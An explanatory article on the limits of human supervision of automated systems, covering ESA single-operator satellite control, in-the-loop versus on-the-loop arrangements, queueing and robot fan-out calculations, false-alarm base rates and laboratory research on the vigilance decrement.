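# Can human operators keep up with high-volume monitoring of satellites and other networked systems?

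## What human supervision of automated networks involves

Human supervision of automated networks means overseeing many machines that mostly run themselves and stepping in when something goes wrong. People supervise satellites, power grids, computer networks and, more recently, fleets of driverless vehicles and AI agents. The machines produce more measurements and warnings than anyone could read. The warnings come at all hours, and a few leave only seconds to act. Engineers and psychologists have studied the job since at least the 1960s and still disagree about how much of it one person can do well.

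From April 2018, one controller at a time ran three space telescopes round the clock from the European Space Agency's (ESA) mission control centre in Darmstadt: XMM-Newton for X-rays, INTEGRAL for gamma rays, and Gaia, which mapped the stars. *Multi-Mission Spacecraft Operations by a single operator with minimal impact on science* (Edirimanne, Coe and colleagues, 2023) describes the arrangement. The controller's screens showed telemetry (measurements a spacecraft sends about its own condition), a timeline of planned events for all three missions, and an alarm (an alert that a person needs to look at) whenever a measurement left its limits. Sending commands to Gaia took so much concentration that ESA set aside two-hour windows for it. During these windows, the software held back all alarms from the other two telescopes except "Super Alarms", which concerned a spacecraft's safety and took precedence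 over work on Gaia.

Written procedures limited what the controller had to decide. For every alarm, ESA has its controllers identify the problem and act at once, following procedures that its engineers wrote before launch. If two of the three telescopes had problems at the same time, another procedure set which to deal with first. When an instrument on XMM-Newton malfunctioned, the controller could put it into a safe state but had little authority beyond that. An automatic procedure or an on-call engineer restarted the instrument. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that advises the US government on space systems, sets out a similar division of work for satellite emergencies. The crew follows mandated steps until the spacecraft is safe, and a response team investigates only after that.

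Engineers on call for ESA had to stay within an hour's travel of the control centre. Armelle Hubault, who took turns on call during the Rosetta comet mission, recalled calls about overheating instruments, a snowed-in ground station that had lost contact, and a spacecraft that had gone into safe mode in the middle of the night. An ordinary shift brought at least a few calls.

If no operator responds to a fault, the outcome depends on the spacecraft. Gaia's on-board software handled most faults by itself. XMM-Newton, launched in 1999 with little autonomy, relied on recovery procedures run from the ground, which work only while the radio link holds. The last resort for most satellites is safe mode, in which the satellite switches to a simpler way of steering that keeps its solar panels facing the sun. Without it, according to a U.S. Air Force safety article, a satellite that loses its orientation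 drains its battery and may stop communicating before any expert could respond. Scientific observations are less protected. In the first months of the three-telescope arrangement, ESA lost whole XMM-Newton observations at weekends and on holidays because nobody was available to restart the instruments.

Some operators have eliminated the night shift. The control centre of Heinrich Hertz, a German communications satellite launched in 2023, is unstaffed outside working hours. Beer, Biggins and Moorhouse (2025), in *Heinrich Hertz Lights Out Geostationary Operations*, described software that checks the telemetry constantly, can start a corrective procedure within 60 seconds, and notifies an on-call operator when a fault needs a person. For security reasons, the notification gives only the severity of the event. The operator then logs in remotely to view the unrestricted data, and can request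 tasks from a prepared list but cannot command the satellite directly. The paper describes no further step if the operator doesn't respond, which presumably leaves the satellite to the automation.

### Who acts when a satellite has to move

Suppose a screening service predicts a conjunction, a close approach between two objects in orbit, in two days, and one of the objects is a satellite with a thruster it can use to move away. With a human in the loop, software may plan the manoeuvre, but the satellite does not carry it out until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the satellite carries out the manoeuvre at the planned time unless a person watching calls it off. If the person has fallen asleep, the in-the-loop satellite stays on course for the close approach, while the on-the-loop satellite moves even if the manoeuvre is a bad idea.

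Such decisions are part of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and steps in when needed. For the satellite, the supervisor decides beforehand what probability of collision justifies a manoeuvre and how much fuel it may use, watches how the manoeuvres turn out, takes over when one looks wrong, and adjusts the threshold afterwards. The same supervisor can be in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others, as the Darmstadt controller was. Many of the automated procedures ran only after the controller had approved them, while a dispatcher program sent XMM-Newton and INTEGRAL their routine commands on schedule without needing approval.

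Satellite operators have a practical reason to move people from in the loop to on the loop. According to NASA, operators conventionally coordinate with each other by calls and emails, which can make a single manoeuvre take several days, and this planning time is one limit on how many satellites an operator can manage. In a NASA experiment, a small Starling satellite planned and carried out its own manoeuvre to resolve a close approach with a Starlink satellite. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, still has an operations team that monitors potential close approaches to space stations and responds to them, in addition to the fleet's collision-avoidance system.

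Either arrangement can exist only on paper. A controller who receives four hundred requests for approval in an hour will approve them without reading, and a right of veto is of very little use if the thruster fires two seconds after the software decides. Whether a human is really supervising therefore depends on what the work demands of the person, not on what the arrangement is called.

### Volume, speed and continuity

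Keeping up involves three demands, and a person can meet two of them comfortably and still fail on the third. Volume is the number of items that arrive. Speed is how much time a person has to act before it is too late. Continuity is how long somebody must stay attentive.

Volume, speed and continuity each make supervision difficult in a different way. An operator can receive too many alerts to get through, even if none is urgent and each takes only a minute. A single event can happen too fast for an operator to respond in time, even one who is fully attentive and sees it happen. After hours of watching with nothing happening, an operator can also miss a signal while looking straight at it, even if it lasts long enough to act on.

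Volume, speed and continuity are all problems in satellite control. The two-hour Gaia windows were a defence against volume. Speed mattered when bad weather over a ground station weakened Gaia's signal, because the controller had to notice and stop the transmission. Any delay lost hundreds or even thousands of packets of data, so ESA automated the response in 2020. Continuity is a concern even with well-trained staff. ESA's *Human dependability* (2010) gives overconfidence among very experienced operators, and the drifting attention that comes with it, as a reason for checklists that controllers must follow rigorously.

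A remedy for one of these demands may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Filtering out minor alerts reduces volume, but a quieter screen is harder to watch. More staff can share a backlog or take turns on a long watch, but adding them can't make any one operator react in half a second. A proposal to "keep a human in the loop" is therefore vague unless it is clear whether the human is supposed to handle high volume, long watches, or fast reactions.

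### What makes a system networked

Machines in a network may share a power line, a ground station, a software version, or just exposure to the same solar storm, so many of them can fail at once. By contrast, a firm that repairs a thousand boilers in separate basements could hire for the average week, because the boilers would fail more or less independently. Shared causes of failure have two consequences for a supervisor.

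One fault can produce many alerts. When a transmission line in a power grid fails, its current shifts onto neighbouring lines, and the equipment along all of them begins to report overloads, voltage changes and open breakers. The operator may face dozens of accurate alarms and must work out which event caused the rest. The cause may also be in a different place from the symptoms. Bruno Sousa (2016), who managed operations for ESA's four Cluster satellites, described a small case in which a problem at the ground station in Kourou, French Guiana, delayed all of the station's automated tasks by five minutes. The control software in Darmstadt, running a contact on a Sunday with nobody in the room, followed its schedule and changed the data rate on a healthy satellite before the station had made the matching change. The software then lost the signal and abandoned the contact.

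Many units can also need help at the same moment. The Kourou antenna was due to serve two Cluster satellites at once that Sunday. On the three-telescope shift, ESA's planners used a tool to keep critical activities on XMM-Newton and INTEGRAL out of Gaia's command windows. This works well for scheduled activities, but faults can't be scheduled. XMM-Newton and INTEGRAL both passed through the Earth's radiation belts and had instruments vulnerable to radiation, and one bad solar event could in principle have tripped equipment on both. A control room staffed for its average workload has no spare capacity for simultaneous faults.

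Sousa drew an optimistic lesson from the incident. He had glanced at a tablet at home, seen that one satellite's data store was not emptying, read the log, driven ten minutes to the control room and restored the link by hand. He concluded that designers need not foresee every failure, as long as the automation recognises when it is safe to proceed and the engineer on call can see clearly what is happening from anywhere. The same staff could then look after more spacecraft. His conclusion seems right for a fault that causes some delay and a short drive, but it is less reassuring about faults that spread faster or occur when the engineer has not thought to look.

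### Where the problem comes from

Sousa described humans as moving from being part of the control loop to supervising it. The idea was by then about fifty years old. In 1967, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague Ferrell had compared the operator of an automated system to a manager with staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results. Much of the early work concerned machines operated from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), for example, considered supervisory control for remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

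*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer runs its own control loop, measuring, acting, measuring the result and correcting itself, with only blanket authorisation from the person. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data for display or translate a command into detailed steps, without acting on feedback. Satellites that avoid collisions by themselves fit the strict sense. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, detecting when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience.

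The difficulty of supervising networks was apparent early on. The workshop report stressed that one supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level control systems, so the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in them at once. The ideal system would therefore supply only the information a decision requires, point out conditions that need attention, and suggest what to do. This is difficult because the computer must already know a good deal about the decision to choose the right information.

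In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered mainly chemical and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tasks amount to watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

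People are bad at monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens, because their attention fades with time (psychologists call this the vigilance decrement). A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem, which is that if a computer got the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has no firm basis for doing so where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

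Taking over from the automation is no easier, because manual skill and working knowledge both decay without use. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, and will also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. The takeover comes when something has already gone wrong and unusual actions are needed. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be less skilled and busier.

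Her argument leaves room for some human supervision. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down. Slower failures leave time for well-practised manual responses. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also allowed that operators who handle frequent alarms all day get plenty of practice. Loss of skill should therefore be a bigger problem in quiet control rooms than in busy ones, though operators in busy rooms still have to cope with the volume of alarms.

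Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. For its three-telescope shift, however, ESA cut controllers' training from ten months to six. It could do so because it also reduced what they were allowed to attempt, a way around the irony that Bainbridge did not dwell on. This left instruments idle whenever the on-call engineer was unavailable. The problem also persists elsewhere. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies remained.

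### The kinds of evidence

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and her knowledge of process plants, and her paper gives no figures for how many machines an operator can supervise or how many seconds they need. Finding these limits takes several methods, since none is sufficient alone. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop compared three. Researchers can observe real systems, but they can't vary conditions at will. In a simulator they can force overloads and failures, though the equipment and training are expensive. Small laboratory tasks are easy to control but may leave out what matters most in the real job.

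Researchers can calculate how many machines one person could serve in principle from how often each machine needs attention and for how long. Laboratory experiments can establish whether a single cause, such as an hour on watch, makes people miss signals. Simulator experiments show what happens when realistic tasks compete and the automation fails without warning. Operating records are needed to find out how many events real fleets generate and how many people handle them, but operators usually compile these records for their own purposes. Field studies of control rooms and review teams can show what people do with the alerts they receive, including the ones they ignore. Accident investigations reconstruct how supervision broke down, often minute by minute, but they start from failures and so cannot show how often supervision succeeds.

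## How much work one operator can handle: the calculations

Whether operators can keep up depends on how often alerts arrive, how long each one takes to handle and how many operators are on duty. Multiplying the arrival rate by the handling time and dividing by the number of operators gives utilisation, the fraction of each operator's time that handling alerts would take up. Above 100 per cent, the backlog grows for as long as alerts keep arriving at that rate. Below 100 per cent, the operators can in principle handle every alert, but alerts may still wait a long time.

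### Why waits grow before operators run out of time

Two operators who share one queue of alerts and spend an average of three minutes on each can handle 40 alerts an hour. If 30 arrive, utilisation is 75 per cent and each operator is free for a quarter of the hour. Some alerts still have to wait, because alerts arrive in clumps and operators can't save the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next busy one.

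Telephone engineers worked out how long such waits last about a century ago. Their formula applies when alerts arrive at random and independently of each other, and when handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alerts take less than the average and a few take much longer. For two operators, with utilisation written as u, it comes to:

average wait = handling time × u² / (1 − u²)

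As u approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For the imaginary desk, the results are as follows.

| Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Alerts waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 12 seconds | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute | 1% |
| 30 | 75% | 4 minutes | 12% |
| 36 | 90% | 13 minutes | 44% |
| 38 | 95% | 28 minutes | 66% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 58 minutes | 81% |

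The average wait rises steeply because a busy desk clears a backlog slowly. Suppose ten extra alerts arrive at once. At 30 alerts an hour, the operators can handle ten more an hour, so they catch up in about an hour. At 38, they can handle only two more an hour, so they need about five hours, and another burst will probably arrive before then. For the same reason, a small improvement helps a busy desk a great deal. At 38 alerts an hour, cutting the handling time from three minutes to two and a half reduces the average wait from 28 minutes to about 4. Adding a third operator instead reduces it to about one minute. All these figures are long-run averages, and at 95 per cent utilisation a single shift could be much better or much worse.

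Waits also depend on how much handling times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treated a team of reviewers as a single server and calculated the average wait by multiplying three factors: congestion, u / (1 − u), where u is utilisation; variability; and the average handling time. The variability factor is 1 for exponential handling times and one half if every task takes the same time. A few very long tasks can make it much larger. With one operator at 90 per cent utilisation and exponential handling times averaging three minutes, alerts wait 27 minutes on average. If 95 per cent of the alerts took one minute and the other 5 per cent took 41 minutes, the average handling time would still be three minutes, but the average wait would be more than two hours.

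Bartolucci and Vivo were interested in AI tools that produce quick drafts for people to check. An error that the reviewer misses can take a long time to repair later, so the queue may grow even if the average task gets shorter. A manager who tracks only average handling time would see an improvement and miss the growing queue.

Whether a wait matters depends on the deadline. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) applied the telephone formula to people who answer AI agents' requests for approval. He compared the average wait with how long an action can still be undone without mounting costs, and argued that human oversight has failed if the wait is longer. In his worked example, software holds every purchase order of €50,000 or more for ten minutes and rejects it if nobody has answered by then.

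The average wait is too lenient a test. At 30 alerts an hour, the imaginary desk's average wait of 4 minutes is well within the ten-minute deadline, yet about one alert in eight would wait longer than ten minutes. Shorter deadlines are harder to meet. Even at 10 alerts an hour, when both operators are idle at once 60 per cent of the time, one alert in ten arrives while both are busy. If alerts need an answer within seconds, adding staff can make late answers rarer but can't rule them out.

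*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if an institution caps its reviewers' time, at 100 hours a week for example, and demand grows at a steady rate, the share of demand it can review must fall towards zero. If an office can check every submission today and submissions double every year, it could check half of them next year and about 3 per cent in five years.

### How many machines one person can run

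Robotics researchers approached the same problem from the side of the machines. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined a robot's neglect time as how long it keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it right. The number of robots one person can run, the fan-out, is:

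fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can run for 10 minutes without attention and then needs one minute of it, the fan-out is 11. The operator spends a minute on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. This schedule requires 100 per cent utilisation and works only if every robot needs help exactly on time. If the 11 robots needed help at random moments, the same kind of queueing calculation gives an average wait of about two minutes for each.

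Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each machine in the example also waits one minute, the number one operator can handle drops from 11 to 6. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, and Cummings and Mitchell treated these as separate delays. They counted a third delay, the time the operator takes to think and respond, as part of the interaction.

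They measured these waits in a simulator, where twelve people, nine with piloting experience, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy, and 264 seconds when the operator was free but hadn't noticed the problem. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, a human-on-the-loop arrangement that gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing. Users of another version, which suggested changes to the schedule, became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are more tentative than the finding that problems went unnoticed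 for long periods.

The corrected formula treats waiting time as fixed, but it depends on the number of machines, so a wait measured with four drones may not hold for eight. The formula also counts time twice in ordinary queueing, when the operator is working on one machine while another waits. If machines need help at random times, an average wait of one minute is compatible with about eight machines, rather than the six the formula gives. The correction seems fair when a machine waits because nobody has noticed it, since the operator's time is then lost. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result only as an upper limit.

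Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Goodrich divided it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer as the fleet grows. Software can choose for the operator, but the operator then has to work out why it picked that robot. They thought the effort of understanding each new situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. Neglect time can also be misleading. It gets longer when a robot is slowed down, even though no more work gets done, and shorter when operators who don't trust a robot step in before they have to.

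In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) expressed the idea in terms of activity time and interaction time, and described how to measure both. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts that their users gained little from adding simulated robots beyond about eight, and that Olsen and Wood expected this plateau to depend heavily on the task. The 2014 paper reports tasks with no plateau. The formula counts one interaction per robot, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that an operator who can send a single command to a whole group escapes that limit. The group must be able to carry out the command without individual help.

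Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to choose fleet sizes for a study. In pilot trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Checking a take-off took the operator about 5 seconds, manual control about 38 and replanning a route about 51. Take-off checks made up roughly half of the interactions, so these times imply a fan-out of between 9 and 12.

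*Reverse to Advance* (2026) suggests an even lighter workload. It uses the time a single robot needed help on each of four tasks to estimate that an operator shared by ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time. The paper adds that these averages don't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait, and that nobody had tried the arrangement with ten robots.

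### Why most alerts can be false

None of these calculations depends on whether the alerts are real. In most monitoring, prevalence (the share of inspected items that are real targets) is so low that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a computer network generates a million events a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events. It raises about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real, so its precision (the share of alerts that are real) is below 1 per cent.

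At three minutes each, those alerts take just over 50 hours of work a day. Two operators on duty around the clock provide only 48 hours. The operators in this example would fall further behind every day, almost entirely because of harmless events.

People tend to ignore prevalence in such judgements, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how this matters in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers logged a million records a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He grouped the day's records into 100,000 events. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the detector would therefore raise about 100 false alarms a day, and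 only about 2 per cent of all its alarms would be real.

A security officer could perhaps check a hundred alarms in a day, but Axelsson believed the officer would learn to ignore them. Although the probabilities follow from Bayes' theorem, this claim about behaviour was a conjecture. He had found no experiments on it in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships.

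In the million-event example, reducing false alarms would help more than catching more attacks. A detector that caught all ten attacks instead of nine would add one real alert. One with a tenth of the false alarms would remove 900 useless alerts, leaving about 109 alerts and five and a half hours of work. Precision would still be only 8 per cent, though, and a stricter detector usually misses more attacks. Requiring a second, equally accurate detector to agree with the original would leave about 8 real alerts and 1 false one if their mistakes were independent, but two detectors that read the same data are likely to share some mistakes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative both to acting on every signal, which is expensive, and to ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

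### Many requests at once

Averages are most misleading when machines fail together. If each of 3,000 driverless vehicles needs a minute of a remote operator's help about once every ten hours, the fleet generates five requests a minute, enough to occupy five operators. With seven on duty, the average wait is about ten seconds.

Now suppose that 1,000 vehicles, a third of the fleet, each request a minute of help within the same ten minutes, as could happen in a power cut like the one that stopped robotaxis in San Francisco. Doing those 1,000 minutes of work in ten minutes would take 100 operators. The seven on duty would need more than two hours, even if no other vehicle requested help. Stopped vehicles that blocked others would lead to more requests.

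The queueing formula does not predict this, because it applies only when requests are independent. The fleet makes about 50 requests in an average ten minutes. If they were independent, the number would rarely exceed 70, and a thousand would be too improbable to plan for. Large fleets would also be easier to staff than small ones, because random variations partly cancel out. When requests have a shared cause, this advantage disappears and the peak grows in proportion to the fleet. Employing 100 people to do the ordinary work of five would be very expensive, so whoever runs a networked fleet has to limit how many machines can request help at once or make sure they can wait safely.

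### Staffing a seat round the clock

Keeping one seat occupied at all hours takes about five people. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, with the rest of the year lost to holidays, sickness and training, covers 1,760 of them. The imaginary two-person desk therefore needs about ten employees, and 100 permanent seats would need about 500. Overlapping shifts for handovers would add to the total.

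A seat staffed around the clock needs five people, so it costs the same to staff whether it receives one alert a night or a hundred. A seat staffed only in office hours needs little more than one person, which helps to explain why the operators of Heinrich Hertz left its control centre empty at night. If two people shared each watch, taking turns every hour because neither could stay attentive for longer, and both had to be on site, the round-the-clock seat would need ten people.

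### What the calculations leave out

In the queueing formulas, an operator starts on the next alert as soon as the last one is finished, works at the same speed throughout the shift, and makes no mistakes. Real operators get tired, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated above 70 per cent utilisation. The unnoticed waits in their own experiment show that even an idle operator doesn't always respond at once. Low utilisation, such as the 8.5 per cent for the person supervising ten robots, therefore doesn't guarantee a quick response.

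Operators under pressure can also skip work. Bartolucci and Vivo found in their model that a rational reviewer with a growing queue lets more items through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. They assumed that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before, and that some errors escape however long the review. As an invented example, suppose that 10 per cent of items contain an error, that no reviewer can detect one in ten of these errors, and that each minute of review halves the number of other errors still undetected. About 2 per cent of items would still contain an undetected error after three minutes of review, compared with 5.5 per cent after one minute.

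If the operators at the imaginary desk, which receives 38 alerts an hour, cut their reviews from three minutes to one, utilisation would fall from 95 per cent to 32 per cent and the average wait from 28 minutes to about 7 seconds. The number of missed errors would more than double, but a manager who watched only the queue would think the problem was solved.

Learning can change the results in either direction. Operators get faster at handling faults they see often, and saving half a minute per alert makes a large difference when alerts are frequent. They may also get faster by assuming that a familiar alert has its usual cause. Skill at handling rare faults decays, as Bainbridge argued, so the three-minute average may be least accurate during an unusual failure.

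The calculations give limits on how much work operators can handle, but they don't measure the quality of the operators' judgements, which an organisation has to test separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. For past cases whose right answers aren't known in advance, it suggests first having people assess them with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

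## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare signals

An operator with time to spare may still miss a fault, although the workload calculations assume otherwise. During the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for blips from German submarines. The longer they had been on watch, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 report by the US National Research Council, recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

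### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth had young servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank white background in regular steps, like the second hand of a clock. They had to press a button whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. Each watch lasted two hours, with nothing else to do. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps every half-hour. At one step a second, roughly one movement in 150 was a signal.

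Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Most later research has found the same pattern, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). In many experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. The two operators in the staffing example, who swap every hour, would therefore each spend much of their turn at this lower accuracy.

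Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call during the watch or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline. Telling watchers how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Hits and false alarms

A watcher's detection rate may fall because double jumps become harder to tell from single ones, or because the watcher sees them as well as before but wants to be surer before pressing the button. Detection rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. In the early 1960s, psychologists began applying signal detection theory to watchkeeping, which separates the two by also counting false alarms.

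The theory treats every event as giving the observer some amount of evidence. Real signals give more on average than harmless events, but the two overlap, so the observer must decide how much evidence is enough. That threshold is the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from harmless events, measured in standard deviations. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both, it comes to:

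d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the observer reports as signals. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. In the invented example below, an observer's hit rate falls from 80 to 65 per cent for three different reasons.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
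|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 65% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 65% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Later, not looking for nearly a fifth of the time | 65% | 8% | 1.8 |

A manager who counted only hits would see the same decline in a stricter observer as in a less sensitive one, but their false alarms would differ. Among 1,000 events of which 10 are real, the stricter observer would catch one or two fewer real events than at the start but raise about 60 fewer false alarms, which could be worthwhile if each false alarm takes an hour to investigate. The less sensitive observer would miss just as many real events and raise about 100 more false alarms than at the start.

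Occasional lapses, when the observer isn't looking, are the hardest problem to diagnose. They reduce both hits and false alarms, as a stricter criterion does, but they also reduce d′, the measure of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate warn that researchers can easily mistake these lapses for a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

### Why researchers disagree about the cause

The disagreement started as soon as psychologists applied the theory. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers became stricter about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they lost sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded about every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Detections didn't fall in Broadbent and Gregory's study, so it was weak evidence about why they fall. However, the pair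 also found no loss of sensitivity in a second study.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that whether sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, falls during a watch depends on the task. His participants listened for three 15-minute periods to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard only tones and listened for one slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, probably because participants became less willing to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only among those who had to judge loudness from memory at the faster rate.

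Later evidence suggested that loss of sensitivity was more common. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority. In 2016, however, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this decline could be an artefact. Most modern tasks are so easy or so short that people make hardly any false alarms. If observers become more reluctant to report a signal, their hits fall, but their false alarms are already too rare to fall much, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity even though none has occurred.

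Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For another, a few named creatures without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity appeared to decline in both groups when the calculation included every word. When it compared only the two kinds of creature, participants had become stricter about responding but no less sensitive.

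Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, objected to both the theory and the methods behind Thomson and colleagues' argument. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the earlier research, and they think it is unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every type of monitoring task. But they accept that a low number of false alarms, or periods of inattention, can make sensitivity seem to decline when it has not. They would like researchers to repeat Parasuraman's classification of tasks with methods that avoid this problem.

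One method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it. If observers become less sensitive, the curve flattens. If they become stricter about what counts as a signal, the curve shifts because they report only stronger ones. If their attention lapses, they miss even some obvious signals, which lowers the top of the curve. McCarley and Yamani, in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), compared the first and last parts of a watch by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

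Evidence for a loss of sensitivity has weakened since then. Hemmerich and colleagues note that later studies using such curves consistently found only stricter criteria and more lapses. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023), an online experiment, compared the first and last four minutes of a watch. It found decisive evidence for both changes but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley and colleagues again found stricter criteria and more lapses, but no change in sensitivity.

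Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, proposed a faster way to collect the missing false alarms. In their suggested task, viewers watch a stream of images, 90 per cent shown for 800 milliseconds and 10 per cent for 1,120, and respond only to the longer ones. Detections start to fall within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decline several times in a session. Changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of long images should encourage more false alarms. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports a version with 56 people in which long images made up 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the stream. Detections again fell over time. A conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attributes the decline to criterion shifts.

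The evidence now favors stricter criteria for reporting a signal and lapses of attention, rather than lost sensitivity, as explanations for why people miss more signals over time. Lost sensitivity may still matter when events come fast and operators must compare each one with something they remember, such as a reading from an hour ago. The recent experiments, which were mostly short, have not ruled this out.

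### Exhausted or bored?

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, compare three explanations for why watchers become stricter and let their attention lapse. The explanations lead to different predictions about a monitoring desk.

According to the overload account, watching is demanding and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Performance should therefore decline most when events come quickly, and operators would need rest and fewer things to inspect. According to the underload account, watching is dull and the mind wanders. Performance should then be worst on quiet night shifts, and removing minor alerts could hurt it further by leaving operators with even less to do. According to the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing the value of watching against the value of doing something else. An operator with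 two screens would then neglect the one that seemed less worthwhile and might even do better on the other.

Some of the older evidence favours the overload account. People detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, presumably because they can't rest between them. But *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) found that regular feedback reduced the decline in performance over time. Overload doesn't easily explain this result, because hearing a score should not restore depleted mental resources. The paper considers several ways to reconcile the two, including that feedback makes people devote more of their remaining resources to the task. It finds no clear reason why feedback would replenish those resources.

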